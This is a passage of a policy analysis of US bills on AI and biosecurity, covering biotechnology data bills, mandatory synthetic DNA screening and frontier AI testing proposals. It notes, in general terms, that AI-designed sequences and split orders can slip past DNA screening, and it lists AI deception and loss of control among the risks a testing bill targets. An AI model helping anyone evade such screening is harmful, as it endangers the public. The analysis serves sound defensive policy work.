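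The Web of Biological Data Act has sponsors from both the biotechnology and AI efforts in Congress. Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on June 11, 2026. The Senate sponsors were Young and Alex Padilla, both commissioners, along with Republican Mike Rounds and New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim. Young and Rounds had been two of the four hosts of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. Supporters present the bill as a way to speed up research and stay ahead of China, according to NSCEB (2026).

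The AI developer Google DeepMind and its sister company in drug discovery, Isomorphic Labs, endorsed every bill in the table except the one on cloud laboratories. They also endorsed S. 3741, which would require screening of synthetic DNA orders. The companies build models that depend on good biological data, so they would benefit directly from the four data and measurement bills. But their support for screening shows that at least one leading AI developer did not see better data and stronger safeguards as alternatives.

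The executive branch has already started on part of the plan. The National Science Foundation announced $400 million for a national network of cloud laboratories that AI can program, in line with the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science. The announcement made the case for the bill less urgent, though a law would still make the network harder for a later administration to cancel.

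None of the five bills seems to have become law by early December. Those that rely on NIST or the National Science Foundation go mostly to House Science and Senate Commerce, while a program on public lands falls under committees with no particular interest in AI. In September, House Science chair Brian Babin introduced his own bill seeking information on federal biotechnology research and its security.

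### A threat assessment and a diplomacy bill

The Engineering Biology Readiness Act (S. 4363) is closer to the original worry about AI and weapons. Engineering biology means systematically redesigning cells to perform a chosen function, which now involves AI design tools. The bill would have the government's next biodefense threat assessment examine the risks of engineering biology and how to modernize the laws, regulations and programs that deal with them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

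S. 4363 takes the same approach as the Markey–Budd assessment bill, with some improvements. It would add the subject to an assessment the government already plans to make, so ASPR would not have to start a new one. The assessment would also cover how to change the law, which gives the assessors a reason to reach conclusions Congress can use. Its main limitation, like the older bill's, is that an assessment puts no duty on anyone who builds AI models or sells DNA. The bill does not seem to have advanced beyond introduction.

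The Biodefense Diplomacy Enhancement Act (H.R. 7653) got further. It would direct the State Department to do more with allies on biotechnology and biosecurity, including coordinating export controls. A House committee approved it 46 to 0, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, and Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, then submitted it as an amendment to the defense bill. It is the clearest case of a biosecurity bill from the commission's agenda succeeding in a civilian committee. But it places no requirements on American companies, and its success shows that members can easily agree on biosecurity when the duties fall on diplomats. The commission's summary does not mention AI.

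### What the commission's tally counts

By the commission's count, as of August 1, 2026, 40 of its 49 recommendations had received "bipartisan legislative action" in at least one chamber. Members had introduced 32 standalone bipartisan bills containing its recommendations, and 26 provisions reflecting them had become law. Those 26 provisions correspond to 25 recommendations, "either in full or in part", according to the September newsletter from NSCEB (2026).

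These are good results for an advisory commission, but the 40 recommendations include many that exist only as pending bills. The 32 bills are those that were introduced, and the figures don't show how many became law on their own. A better measure of success is the share of recommendations that had become law in some form, which was just over half.

Even that measure is generous, because a provision can count as reflecting a recommendation "in part" when, like Section 246, it only requires the Pentagon to assess a grand challenge. A provision can also reflect a recommendation without the commission having caused it. BIOSECURE had strong support in the House before the commission made its final recommendations, although the commission had also backed the bill in May 2024. The tally also does not measure the money agencies spend or the work they complete, which will determine whether the laws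 achieve anything.

On January 1, two weeks after the defense act became law, the commission counted 21 enacted provisions. Its count reached 26 by June 1 and was still 26 on August 1. Members introduced more standalone bills in those two months, raising the total from 29 to 32, but no more provisions were enacted without another large law to carry them.

The tally also combines every recommendation, from farm policy to financing, so it cannot show whether safety proposals did worse than others. The commission's authority expires on December 31, 2026, three days before all the pending bills lapse. The commission has begun publishing draft text that members of the next Congress could use for proposals nobody has introduced.

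### Why measures on misuse moved less

Measures that promote biotechnology and AI became law through the armed services committees, but the main proposals against misuse did not. The commission's report partly explains the difference. It treated AI mostly as a means of progress, and only recommendation 4.4a directly addressed accidents and misuse, so members who wanted to carry out the report had many more proposals for promoting these technologies to choose from.

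The defense act does much to explain why anything passed. But a misuse measure can be included in the same bill, as section 1654 was in the Senate committee, so the choice of bill alone does not explain why misuse measures fared differently. Committee jurisdiction explains more. The armed services committees can tell the Pentagon what to research and buy, which suits proposals for data standards, laboratories and a management office. Misuse measures often need authority over private model developers or DNA companies, which belongs to other committees. Khanna made the general point in July 2025, saying much of the remaining work lay within "the jurisdiction of other committees". Section 1654 avoided the problem by regulating the Pentagon's purchases.

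Federal cost only partly explains which proposals passed. Low cost helped the promotional measures that passed. The Senate committee's four AI-biology additions came to $20 million, and Congress reduced the expensive grand challenge to a study. But several measures on misuse would also be cheap. S. 4363 would add a subject to an existing assessment, and NIST would need little money to write a screening standard. The cost to companies may matter more, because rules on models or DNA orders create expenses for private firms, which can lobby against them.

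The China argument also helped some proposals more than others. Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026) quotes the commission's description of biotechnology as the "next battlefield" between the United States and China. The argument worked for restrictions as well as research, as BIOSECURE and the contracting ban show, but it is strongest when the danger is a Chinese company or the Chinese military. It does little to build support for a rule meant to stop an American amateur from misusing a chatbot, and it can weaken support if members fear the rule will slow American developers.

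The argument also has less influence on Congress when acting on it would threaten a powerful American industry. Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the same defense act, according to *2026 NDAA*, a summary from the US-China Business Council. That bill would have made American chipmakers serve domestic buyers first and further restricted AI chip exports.

The commissioners' committee seats mattered most in the House. Khanna's subcommittee passed four of the House committee's biotechnology provisions in 2025, and a year later the full committee added the cloud laboratory pilot to that subcommittee's part of the bill. In the Senate, neither Young nor Padilla sat on Armed Services, yet that committee proposed the Management Office, which had no direct counterpart in the House bill, and later wrote section 1654. A seat on the right committee therefore made it easier to get provisions adopted,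 but sympathetic colleagues and a well-prepared proposal could also get them adopted. Khanna's seat did not prevent amendments on misuse, so the emphasis on research also reflects the commissioners' choices about which proposals to push first.

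## Bills to require screening of synthetic DNA orders

The commerce and science committees have most of the authority over private DNA companies and received the most direct proposals on misuse. Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced bills that would help or require companies to check who orders synthetic DNA and what that DNA could do. In November 2026 the White House adopted its own screening policy, which covers only buyers who take federal research money. The pending bills differ mostly in how much of the remaining market they would cover.

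### How screening works

Biologists order DNA by sending a supplier a sequence of letters that stand for DNA's chemical units, or nucleotides. The supplier builds the molecule and ships it, often within days. Customers can join the pieces into genes, or even the complete genome of a virus. After scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private organizations began guarding against misuse, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. In the mid-2000s, these organizations developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

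Under federal rules issued in 2024, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains them, suppliers used software to compare every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order with known sequences and find its "best match", the one it most resembled. A stretch counted as a "sequence of concern" if its best match came from a pathogen or toxin on the federal select agent list or, for international orders, the export control list. Suppliers could ignore a stretch identical to one in an unregulated organism, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives.

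Vaccine developers have legitimate reasons to order pieces of dangerous viruses, so when an order matches one, suppliers also check who is buying and why. Under federal guidance, suppliers should confirm that everyone who will receive a sequence of concern is legitimate, and all parties should record any transfers, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. Records make it possible to reassess an order that looked harmless after a later one raises concern. In its guide to the 2024 rules, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) told makers of synthesis machines to keep screening records, including those of flagged orders, for at least three years and to report suspicions to the FBI.

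Benchtop synthesizers make screening harder because a laboratory that owns one can print its own DNA without ordering from a supplier. The check has to happen inside the machine, when someone buys the machine, or both.

### Why AI weakens the sequence check

The biotechnology commission had warned that screening against lists of known dangers fails to catch AI-designed proteins. A protein's function depends largely on the shape it folds into, and very different sequences can fold into similar shapes. A toxin redesigned with a biological design tool might therefore keep its effect even though its sequence most closely matches a harmless protein or has no match.

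The health department anticipated this problem. Its voluntary guidance for the industry (HHS, 2023) recommended ways to identify sequences designed to evade the lists, including sequences with no best match in GenBank, the main public database. The department also wanted screening to expand from regulated organisms to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Both require software to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. Most unfamiliar sequences are harmless, so cautious screening would flag many legitimate orders for human review.

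NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a different approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. It is a proof of concept for watermarking AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function, so that a supplier could tell where a design came from. The watermark would help only with designs from developers who add it, and a person planning harm could choose a model without it.

AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own have added to the pressure. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that many current screening methods may be inadequate without further patches. All three work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that promotes screening, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. They add that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they might give it lower priority.

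Checking the customer helps even when the sequence is entirely new, because the supplier can learn whether the buyer is a working laboratory with a plausible project. AI therefore strengthens the case for checking customers on every order, including those the screening software does not flag.

### The 2023 bill and the 2024 framework

Edward Markey introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act in the Senate (S. 2400) and Anna Eshoo introduced it in the House (H.R. 4702) in July 2023, the same week as the Markey–Budd bills. It would have worked through the health department, requiring recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. It lapsed with the 118th Congress. By July 2025 Julia Brownley, a California Democrat, was leading a bipartisan effort in both chambers for a similar requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy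 group, welcomed the effort in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), addressed to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The executive branch adopted a screening requirement before Congress did. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a screening framework, and OSTP released it on April 29, 2024. As a condition of federal life-science funding, researchers were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers and makers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers attested to their own compliance, so the framework relied on buyers and competitors to notice careless screening.

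The framework was also easy to undo. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House missed the order's deadline by 15 months, leaving grantees and suppliers with rules the government had already promised to change. ARI had argued that Congress should write the requirement into law to prevent "policy whiplash" between administrations. It also wanted a legal process for updating the technical rules, so that agencies could respond to new threats without a new act each time.

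The Trump administration's AI Action Plan describes gene synthesis screening as a critical safeguard, according to AEI, so the delay did not reflect a change of view about AI. Two administrations that disagreed about most AI policy both supported screening, but they still took two and a half years to replace a framework that relied on suppliers' own assurances with one that included outside checks.

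### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. It will be phased in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

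To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST has verified. Under the 2024 rules, suppliers used a 200-nucleotide window. A supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers by posing as an adversary (red-teaming). The health department and the Agriculture Department will keep the public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

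The strictest rules apply to new benchtop machines, which must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, though limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has checked. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of machines. Unlike a check on the buyer, a lock in the machine also helps when the owner is honest but a student or visitor is not.

The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. Compliance affects federal payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to buy all their DNA from approved suppliers, and suppliers a strong reason to seek approval.

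*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports what three biosecurity experts told *Science* about the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary practice to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but pointed out that it covers only federally funded researchers and that someone could still order many short pieces from different suppliers and assemble them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules apply only in the United States and only to new machines. The policy encourages makers to take back old machines but does not require it.

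### H.R. 3029: voluntary standards

Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican who had served on the House AI task force, introduced the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act in April 2025. The bill went to the House Science Committee, which said in a one-line summary, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, that it would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation".

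The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) would have NIST carry out measurement research on five subjects:

- the accuracy and reliability of screening
- security for databases of dangerous sequences
- technical guidance for putting screening into practice
- standards for judging whether a supplier's system works
- ways to measure whether any of this has an effect.

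NIST would also convene a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on best practices. The consortium's findings would go to Congress within 18 months of its first meeting, but the bill sets no date for that meeting. The bill authorizes $5 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2031, or $25 million in total. This would come from funds Congress has already authorized for NIST's laboratories, so the new work would compete with existing projects for money.

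H.R. 3029 is the only one of the main screening bills known to mention AI by name. It would make NIST responsible for developing best practices for managing the risks of engineering biology, "including risks associated with the use of artificial intelligence". That wording could extend beyond DNA orders, for instance to guidance on design tools in a laboratory, but whatever NIST produced would be voluntary.

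The House passed the bill on July 20, 2026, without a roll call, under a procedure for measures with broad support that requires a two-thirds majority. The debate, in the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), shows why the bill was easy to support. Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, stressed that NIST "does not regulate industry" and that the bill creates no new regulatory regime. Salinas cited AI systems that design sequences as a reason to act and mentioned Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer in Salinas's district. The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to the Commerce Committee, the last action that BillTrack50 records.

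NSTM-6 has since directed NIST to write standards and test screeners, which covers much of what H.R. 3029 would do. The bill would still give the work a legal basis and authorize a sum for it, which NIST will need because its duties under the policy depend on available funding.

### S. 3741: Commerce as regulator

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act is much more ambitious. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced it on January 29, 2026 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, on which Klobuchar sits. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) trace it partly to the biotechnology commission's recommendation on oversight. In the sponsors' announcement, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security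 Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), Cotton warned that American innovations could fall into the hands of bad actors or suffer under outdated federal policies.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the commerce secretary one year to issue binding rules for anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to buyers in the United States, and for anyone who makes and sells synthesis machines there. The rules would cover foreign companies that ship to American customers, but apparently not American companies that sell only abroad. The definition mentions resellers of machines but not resellers of DNA, so it is open to argument whether the rules would cover a company that buys DNA from a maker and resells it.

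Covered companies would have to screen orders against a federal list of sequences of concern and verify customers' identity and legitimacy. The secretary would have to keep the list current, with a public docket for suggestions and a fast procedure for provisional additions. Auditors would check the companies and test them at random intervals by posing as an adversary. A company that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem, and could then lose its approved status.

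The attorney general could sue violators, and a court could order them to stop or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. Both limits would rise with inflation. The bill's enforcement clause cites a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. It covers violations of the screening rules but not of a separate rule that recipients of federal funds must buy from compliant suppliers. The bill also does not explicitly require record-keeping or reporting of suspicious orders to the FBI, although Commerce could probably write both into the rules.

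The last part of the bill would require the director of OSTP, within 90 days of enactment, to assess all federal biosecurity and biosafety powers, identify gaps and overlaps, and produce a plan for fixing them. Within another 90 days, the director would have to report to Congress and begin carrying out the plan. Congress might therefore receive the plan only as the White House began to act on it, though the director could use only powers that existing law provides. The sponsors describe DNA screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a comprehensive strategy.

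| | NSTM-6 | H.R. 3029 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Recipients of federal life-science money, and suppliers that want their business | NIST | Companies selling DNA or synthesis machines to US buyers |
| Who sets the rules | White House, with NIST standards | NIST and a consortium, all voluntary | Commerce Department, with NIST support |
| Proof of compliance | NIST verifies screeners and red-teams them and suppliers | Best practices that companies may adopt | Audits and random red-teaming |
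| Penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, False Claims Act liability | None | Up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies |
| Money | Subject to available funding | $5 million a year, 2027–2031 | No sum authorized |
| Updates | Review at least every four years | Consortium revises practices periodically | Rules reviewed at least every two years |

### H.R. 10197: the House counterpart

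House members introduced H.R. 10197, "To improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce", on August 31, 2026, with bipartisan support. The House referred it to Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197*. The phrase "interstate and foreign commerce" suggests that the bill would regulate sales, because House rules give that committee jurisdiction over such commerce generally. A bill that relied on research grants or voluntary standards would have had less need of the phrase.

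NTI treats H.R. 10197 and S. 3741 as alternative ways to cover buyers outside the federal policy and urges their sponsors to merge them. It wants the merged bill to have the Commerce Department issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, as in S. 3741. It also wants the bill to cover resellers and sales to foreign customers, and to have NIST verify screeners and test them against AI-designed sequences. S. 3741 does not clearly include any of these additional provisions. They may come from H.R. 10197, although NSTM-6 already provides for NIST verification.

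The referral also changes which committees would control a merged bill. House Science approved H.R. 3029, but a compromise that regulates sales would need support from Senate Commerce and from House Energy and Commerce, which has not yet acted on screening this Congress.

### A buyer outside the federal policy

Suppose a start-up funded only by private investors orders a 900-nucleotide gene from a small supplier that sells only to private firms. NSTM-6 would require a check on an order of that length if the buyer had a federal grant. Because the start-up has no federal money and the supplier has no federally funded customers to lose, neither has a duty to do anything.

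The result might be different if the start-up used a large supplier that also sells to universities. That supplier would need NIST-verified screening for its university orders and might find it simplest to screen every order the same way. The policy encourages this in general terms but does not require it. A buyer who wanted to avoid a check would go to a supplier that does not screen, so voluntary screening by large suppliers is least effective against the buyers of greatest concern.

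H.R. 3029 would give the small supplier better software and a standard to follow, without requiring it to use either. S. 3741 would require it to check the order against the federal list and confirm that the start-up is a real company with a legitimate use for the gene. The bill lets suppliers offer faster review to institutional customers with a record of legitimacy. A new company has no such record, so its first order might take longer than a university's. A supplier that skipped the checks could face damages of up to $750,000. H.R. 10197 would probably cover the order too, since NTI presents it as a remedy for this gap.

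The start-up might instead buy a benchtop machine. NSTM-6 requires a built-in lock for purchases backed by federal life-science funding, so a maker could in principle sell private customers an unlocked version. S. 3741 covers the maker but does not specify that each job on the machine must pass a check, so Commerce would have to settle that in its rules. Neither measure deals well with machines already in laboratories.

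If the start-up later won a small federal research grant, NSTM-6 would apply to it. Coverage thus depends on federal funding, which has little to do with the risk of misuse. The policy's supporters can reply that a president acting alone has few other options. The government can set conditions on its own grants without a new law, but only Congress could impose penalties on a private sale between two companies.

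### Objections and replies

S. 3741 never uses the term "artificial intelligence", and it requires screening only for sequences on the federal list. A provider could therefore fill an order for a design that resembles nothing on the list without breaking the rule. The bill partly addresses new designs by having NIST develop guidelines for deciding when a novel sequence is of concern and research models that predict function from sequence. But the guidelines and research would only help to improve the list, and nobody is likely to nominate a design that one person has made in private and never published.

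Under another clause, the new rules would replace any voluntary federal guidelines on screening, including the health department's 2023 advice to look for sequences designed to evade the lists. Unless Commerce copied that advice into its rules, suppliers would have less federal guidance on AI-designed sequences than before. NTI's proposal that NIST test screeners against such sequences is a better answer, because it would measure whether software catches them without anyone having to list them in advance.

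Esvelt's point about split orders applies to any system in which each supplier sees only its own sales. S. 3741 would address this by requiring that suppliers' systems be able to send information about suspicious orders, with customers' privacy protected, to a central mechanism that looks for related orders across companies. NIST-verified screeners could do something similar under NSTM-6 if a few of them served most suppliers. However, the mechanism in S. 3741 would receive orders for "potential sequences of concern", and a short enough piece may not look like one.

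Monrad and colleagues report that researchers can now assemble genomes from much shorter pieces of DNA, which means screening gene-length sequences is not enough by itself. S. 3741 sets no minimum length for screening, so Commerce could lower the threshold by regulation as laboratory methods improve. Each reduction would also flag more harmless orders, because shorter sequences are more likely to appear in many organisms.

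The costs fall on suppliers, universities and the government. Suppliers must pay for software and staff to review flagged orders, and will pass some of that cost on to customers. Esvelt expects NSTM-6 to add a great deal of work for university biosafety officers. The government has to pay for standards, audits and tests, but S. 3741 would give Commerce and NIST a long list of duties without authorizing any money. H.R. 3029 includes $5 million a year, the only specific sum in the three texts in the table, so the two bills would work better together than either would alone.

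The sponsors of S. 3741 tried to limit the burden on industry with faster review for established institutions, exemptions from customer checks for clearly harmless products, and technical help with ambiguous results. NTI notes that suppliers that screen orders have had to compete with companies that skip the safeguards. A rule for the whole market would remove that disadvantage, and major American synthesis companies support such a rule.

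Their support also raises the worry of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this among the main risks of screening policy. Large suppliers already have compliance departments and will have more influence than small ones when Commerce consults industry about the list and the exemptions. A fixed maximum penalty of $750,000 could ruin a small company but be manageable for a large one. High compliance costs would also discourage new competitors.

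Some features of S. 3741 would make regulatory capture harder. Random tests by outsiders would provide evidence of performance that does not come from the companies, and the public docket would let academic researchers propose sequences that suppliers would prefer to ignore. Smaller firms would not have to build their own systems if they could buy screening as a service. Hopkins recommends expanding the American third-party screening industry, and free open-source software already exists. These measures would reduce the advantage of size, but large suppliers would still influence the details.

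S. 3741 displaces voluntary federal guidelines but does not address state law, so a state could probably add its own requirements as long as they did not conflict with the federal rules. Suppliers ship nationwide and would prefer a single standard. People who want strict screening may welcome the omission, because states could act if Commerce wrote weak rules. Congress could settle the question in one sentence, but overriding state law is often contentious, and leaving the question open may have made the bill easier to introduce.

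Some critics think screening is too narrow an approach. 王 reports Gronvall's concern that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and that screening is only one of several tools. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. This argument is more about budgets than about the bills, since screening costs the government little compared with a stockpile. The PAHPA renewal and the screening bills address different stages of the same emergency.

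### Prospects

NTI is aiming for enactment early in the 120th Congress, which suggests that even the bills' supporters did not expect S. 3741 or H.R. 10197 to pass in the last weeks of the 119th. H.R. 3029 is closest to becoming law, since the Senate only has to pass the House text and the president sign it, but it too will lapse on January 3. Supporters of mandatory screening will start again with unusual allies, including the chief executives of several AI companies, who signed an open letter supporting it in June 2026 (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

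NSTM-6 may help or hurt the bills. It will create verified screeners, a working list and a group of approved suppliers with an interest in making their competitors follow the same rules. A later statute could extend that system to everyone, which would be cheaper than building a new one at Commerce. But members wary of regulation can now argue that the White House has dealt with the problem, and the gap for privately funded buyers is hard to explain briefly. Hopkins also names congressional gridlock as an obstacle and notes that requirements for access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

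Markey and Eshoo's 2023 bill relied on the health department, while later bills, including S. 3741, give the main work to NIST and Commerce. Even NSTM-6 leaves the health department with little more than the list of suppliers. AI helped make the subject urgent, but the bills went to committees that already oversaw standards and commerce, and at least one bill had local interests behind it because a DNA manufacturer was in a sponsor's district.

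All three bills deal with the companies that make DNA and would place no new duties on AI developers. One advantage is that a supplier can stop a dangerous order whichever AI model helped to write it, including an open model that its developer can no longer control. But screening would not stop a chatbot from helping someone who already has a pathogen. Congress would have to regulate the models to address that.

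## Bills on advanced AI models that name biological weapons

On July 25, 2023, a week after Markey and Budd announced their bills, senators heard a direct argument for regulating advanced AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Four of the five senators present later sponsored a measure on testing AI models or screening DNA orders.

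### Amodei's warning and the evidence for it

Some steps in making a biological weapon depend on expert knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. Amodei (2023) reported in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that the models of the day could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He warned that models expected in two to three years posed a substantial risk of filling in all of them unless developers added safeguards. At the hearing, he named 2025 and 2026 as the most likely dates.

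The finding about current models came from an experiment. Amodei described it only in outline and offered senators private briefings on the rest. He said the officials he had briefed found the results disquieting. Nobody outside the briefings could check the study, but publishing it in full might have shown an attacker which steps AI could help with.

The forecast rested on Amodei's estimates that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the effective computing power used in training grew roughly 6- to 20-fold a year. That is a good reason to expect much more capable models, but weaker evidence that they would supply everything a novice needs, because some of what a novice lacks is hands-on laboratory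 practice.

Six months later, the biotechnology commission's staff also saw little added risk from chatbots, but because they thought chatbots offered only information already on the internet. Anthropic had found that chatbots were starting to provide information that was not online.

Amodei asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, with biological misuse among the top priorities. He suggested that NIST oversee the testing, but told the senators he did not mind whether they created a new agency or extended an existing one. He also conceded that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

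### How the senators used it

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, used the warning to argue for a new regulator. He proposed licenses for companies doing high-risk AI work and audits by outsiders or, preferably, by the new agency. He said the "biological, most severe dangers" might be only two years away, so Congress could not delay as it had on social media.

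Blumenthal also changed the claim by speaking of an AI that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own", whereas Anthropic had studied people misusing a chatbot. The two dangers need different safeguards, because refusing dangerous requests and checking users can stop a person but do little against a system that attacks on its own.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, listed four priorities, which were workers, children, consumers and national security. His national security questions were about computer chips and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He also pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic and criticized the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened material for ChatGPT. Near the end he asked each witness what Congress should do first, and Amodei said testing.

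Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) fits the hearing's opening statements better than the questions. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), senators spent much of their time on election deepfakes, scams, privacy and the control of AI by a few large companies. Amy Klobuchar, who later co-sponsored the DNA screening bill S. 3741, asked about elections and fraud. The hearing shows that both parties had heard the biological argument, but not that it united them. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill a few weeks earlier to let people sue AI companies.

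### The Romney bill: a power to block release

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616) on December 19, 2024. His co-sponsors were the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, the Republican Jerry Moran and the independent Angus King. The announcement from Senator Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described the bill as dealing "exclusively" with extreme threats to national security. The bill covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

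The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would regulate models available in the United States that took more than 10^26 operations (calculations) to train and are either general-purpose or designed for work in one of five risk areas.

Before releasing such a model, a developer would have to run an evaluation designed by the office and send it the results. The office could then review the model within 90 days and prohibit its release if the developer had not done enough to address the risks. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could bring up to ten years in prison, and other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not explicitly require a developer to delay release during the 90 days, although the commerce secretary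 could set timelines by regulation.

The office would measure uplift by estimating how well a person could create a threat without any covered model, then determining whether the new model raised that baseline. This standard is stricter than comparing a new model with those already on sale, because a developer could not defend a dangerous model by pointing to a similar one from a competitor.

One problem is the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, which also applies to biological design tools. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, still in force when Romney introduced the bill, required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences from 10^23 operations, a thousand times fewer. The bill would therefore have left out tools that the order already covered. The threshold would also become less useful for general-purpose models as algorithms improved. If their efficiency doubled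 each year, the rate Amodei gave, a model trained two years later with a quarter of the computing power would match a model at the threshold but would not be reviewed. The commerce secretary would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

The other problem is that "developer" includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, or adjusts it with further training. A small firm adapting a large open model for customer service would have to run the weapons evaluation before offering its version. There is a reason to include fine-tuning, because Bengio had told the 2023 hearing that someone can cheaply retrain a public model for a harmful purpose. But the requirement conflicts with the sponsors' own statement that new rules should not keep new companies out.

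Two AI policy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, welcomed the bill. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the center's director called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and it lapsed about two weeks later when the Congress ended. Romney retired at the same time.

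### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: a duty to take part in testing

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but applies regardless of a model's purpose. The Energy Department would set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to join it and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

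The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* never mentions biology, although it is usually grouped with measures on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Its list of incidents to test for includes loss of human control, deception by the system, threats to infrastructure, damage to the labor market, and "weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government. Helping a user with a pathogen would count as weaponization if the user belonged to one of those groups. It is less clear whether an American acting alone would count as an adversary of the government.

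The bill would require developers to take part in the program but not to pass its tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that the department had found dangerous. The department would report the results to the developer and, within 360 days of enactment, recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which might include licenses or a new agency. In 2023 Blumenthal had wanted to create the agency first, but under this bill the department would collect evidence before Congress decided. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

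The Energy Department suits the biological part of the work because it can run classified tests. An evaluator who finds that a model gives useful advice on making a virus more dangerous has good reason not to publish the details. The bill would also give the government access to models, which the Markey–Budd assessment bill did not, and more access than any other bill described here.

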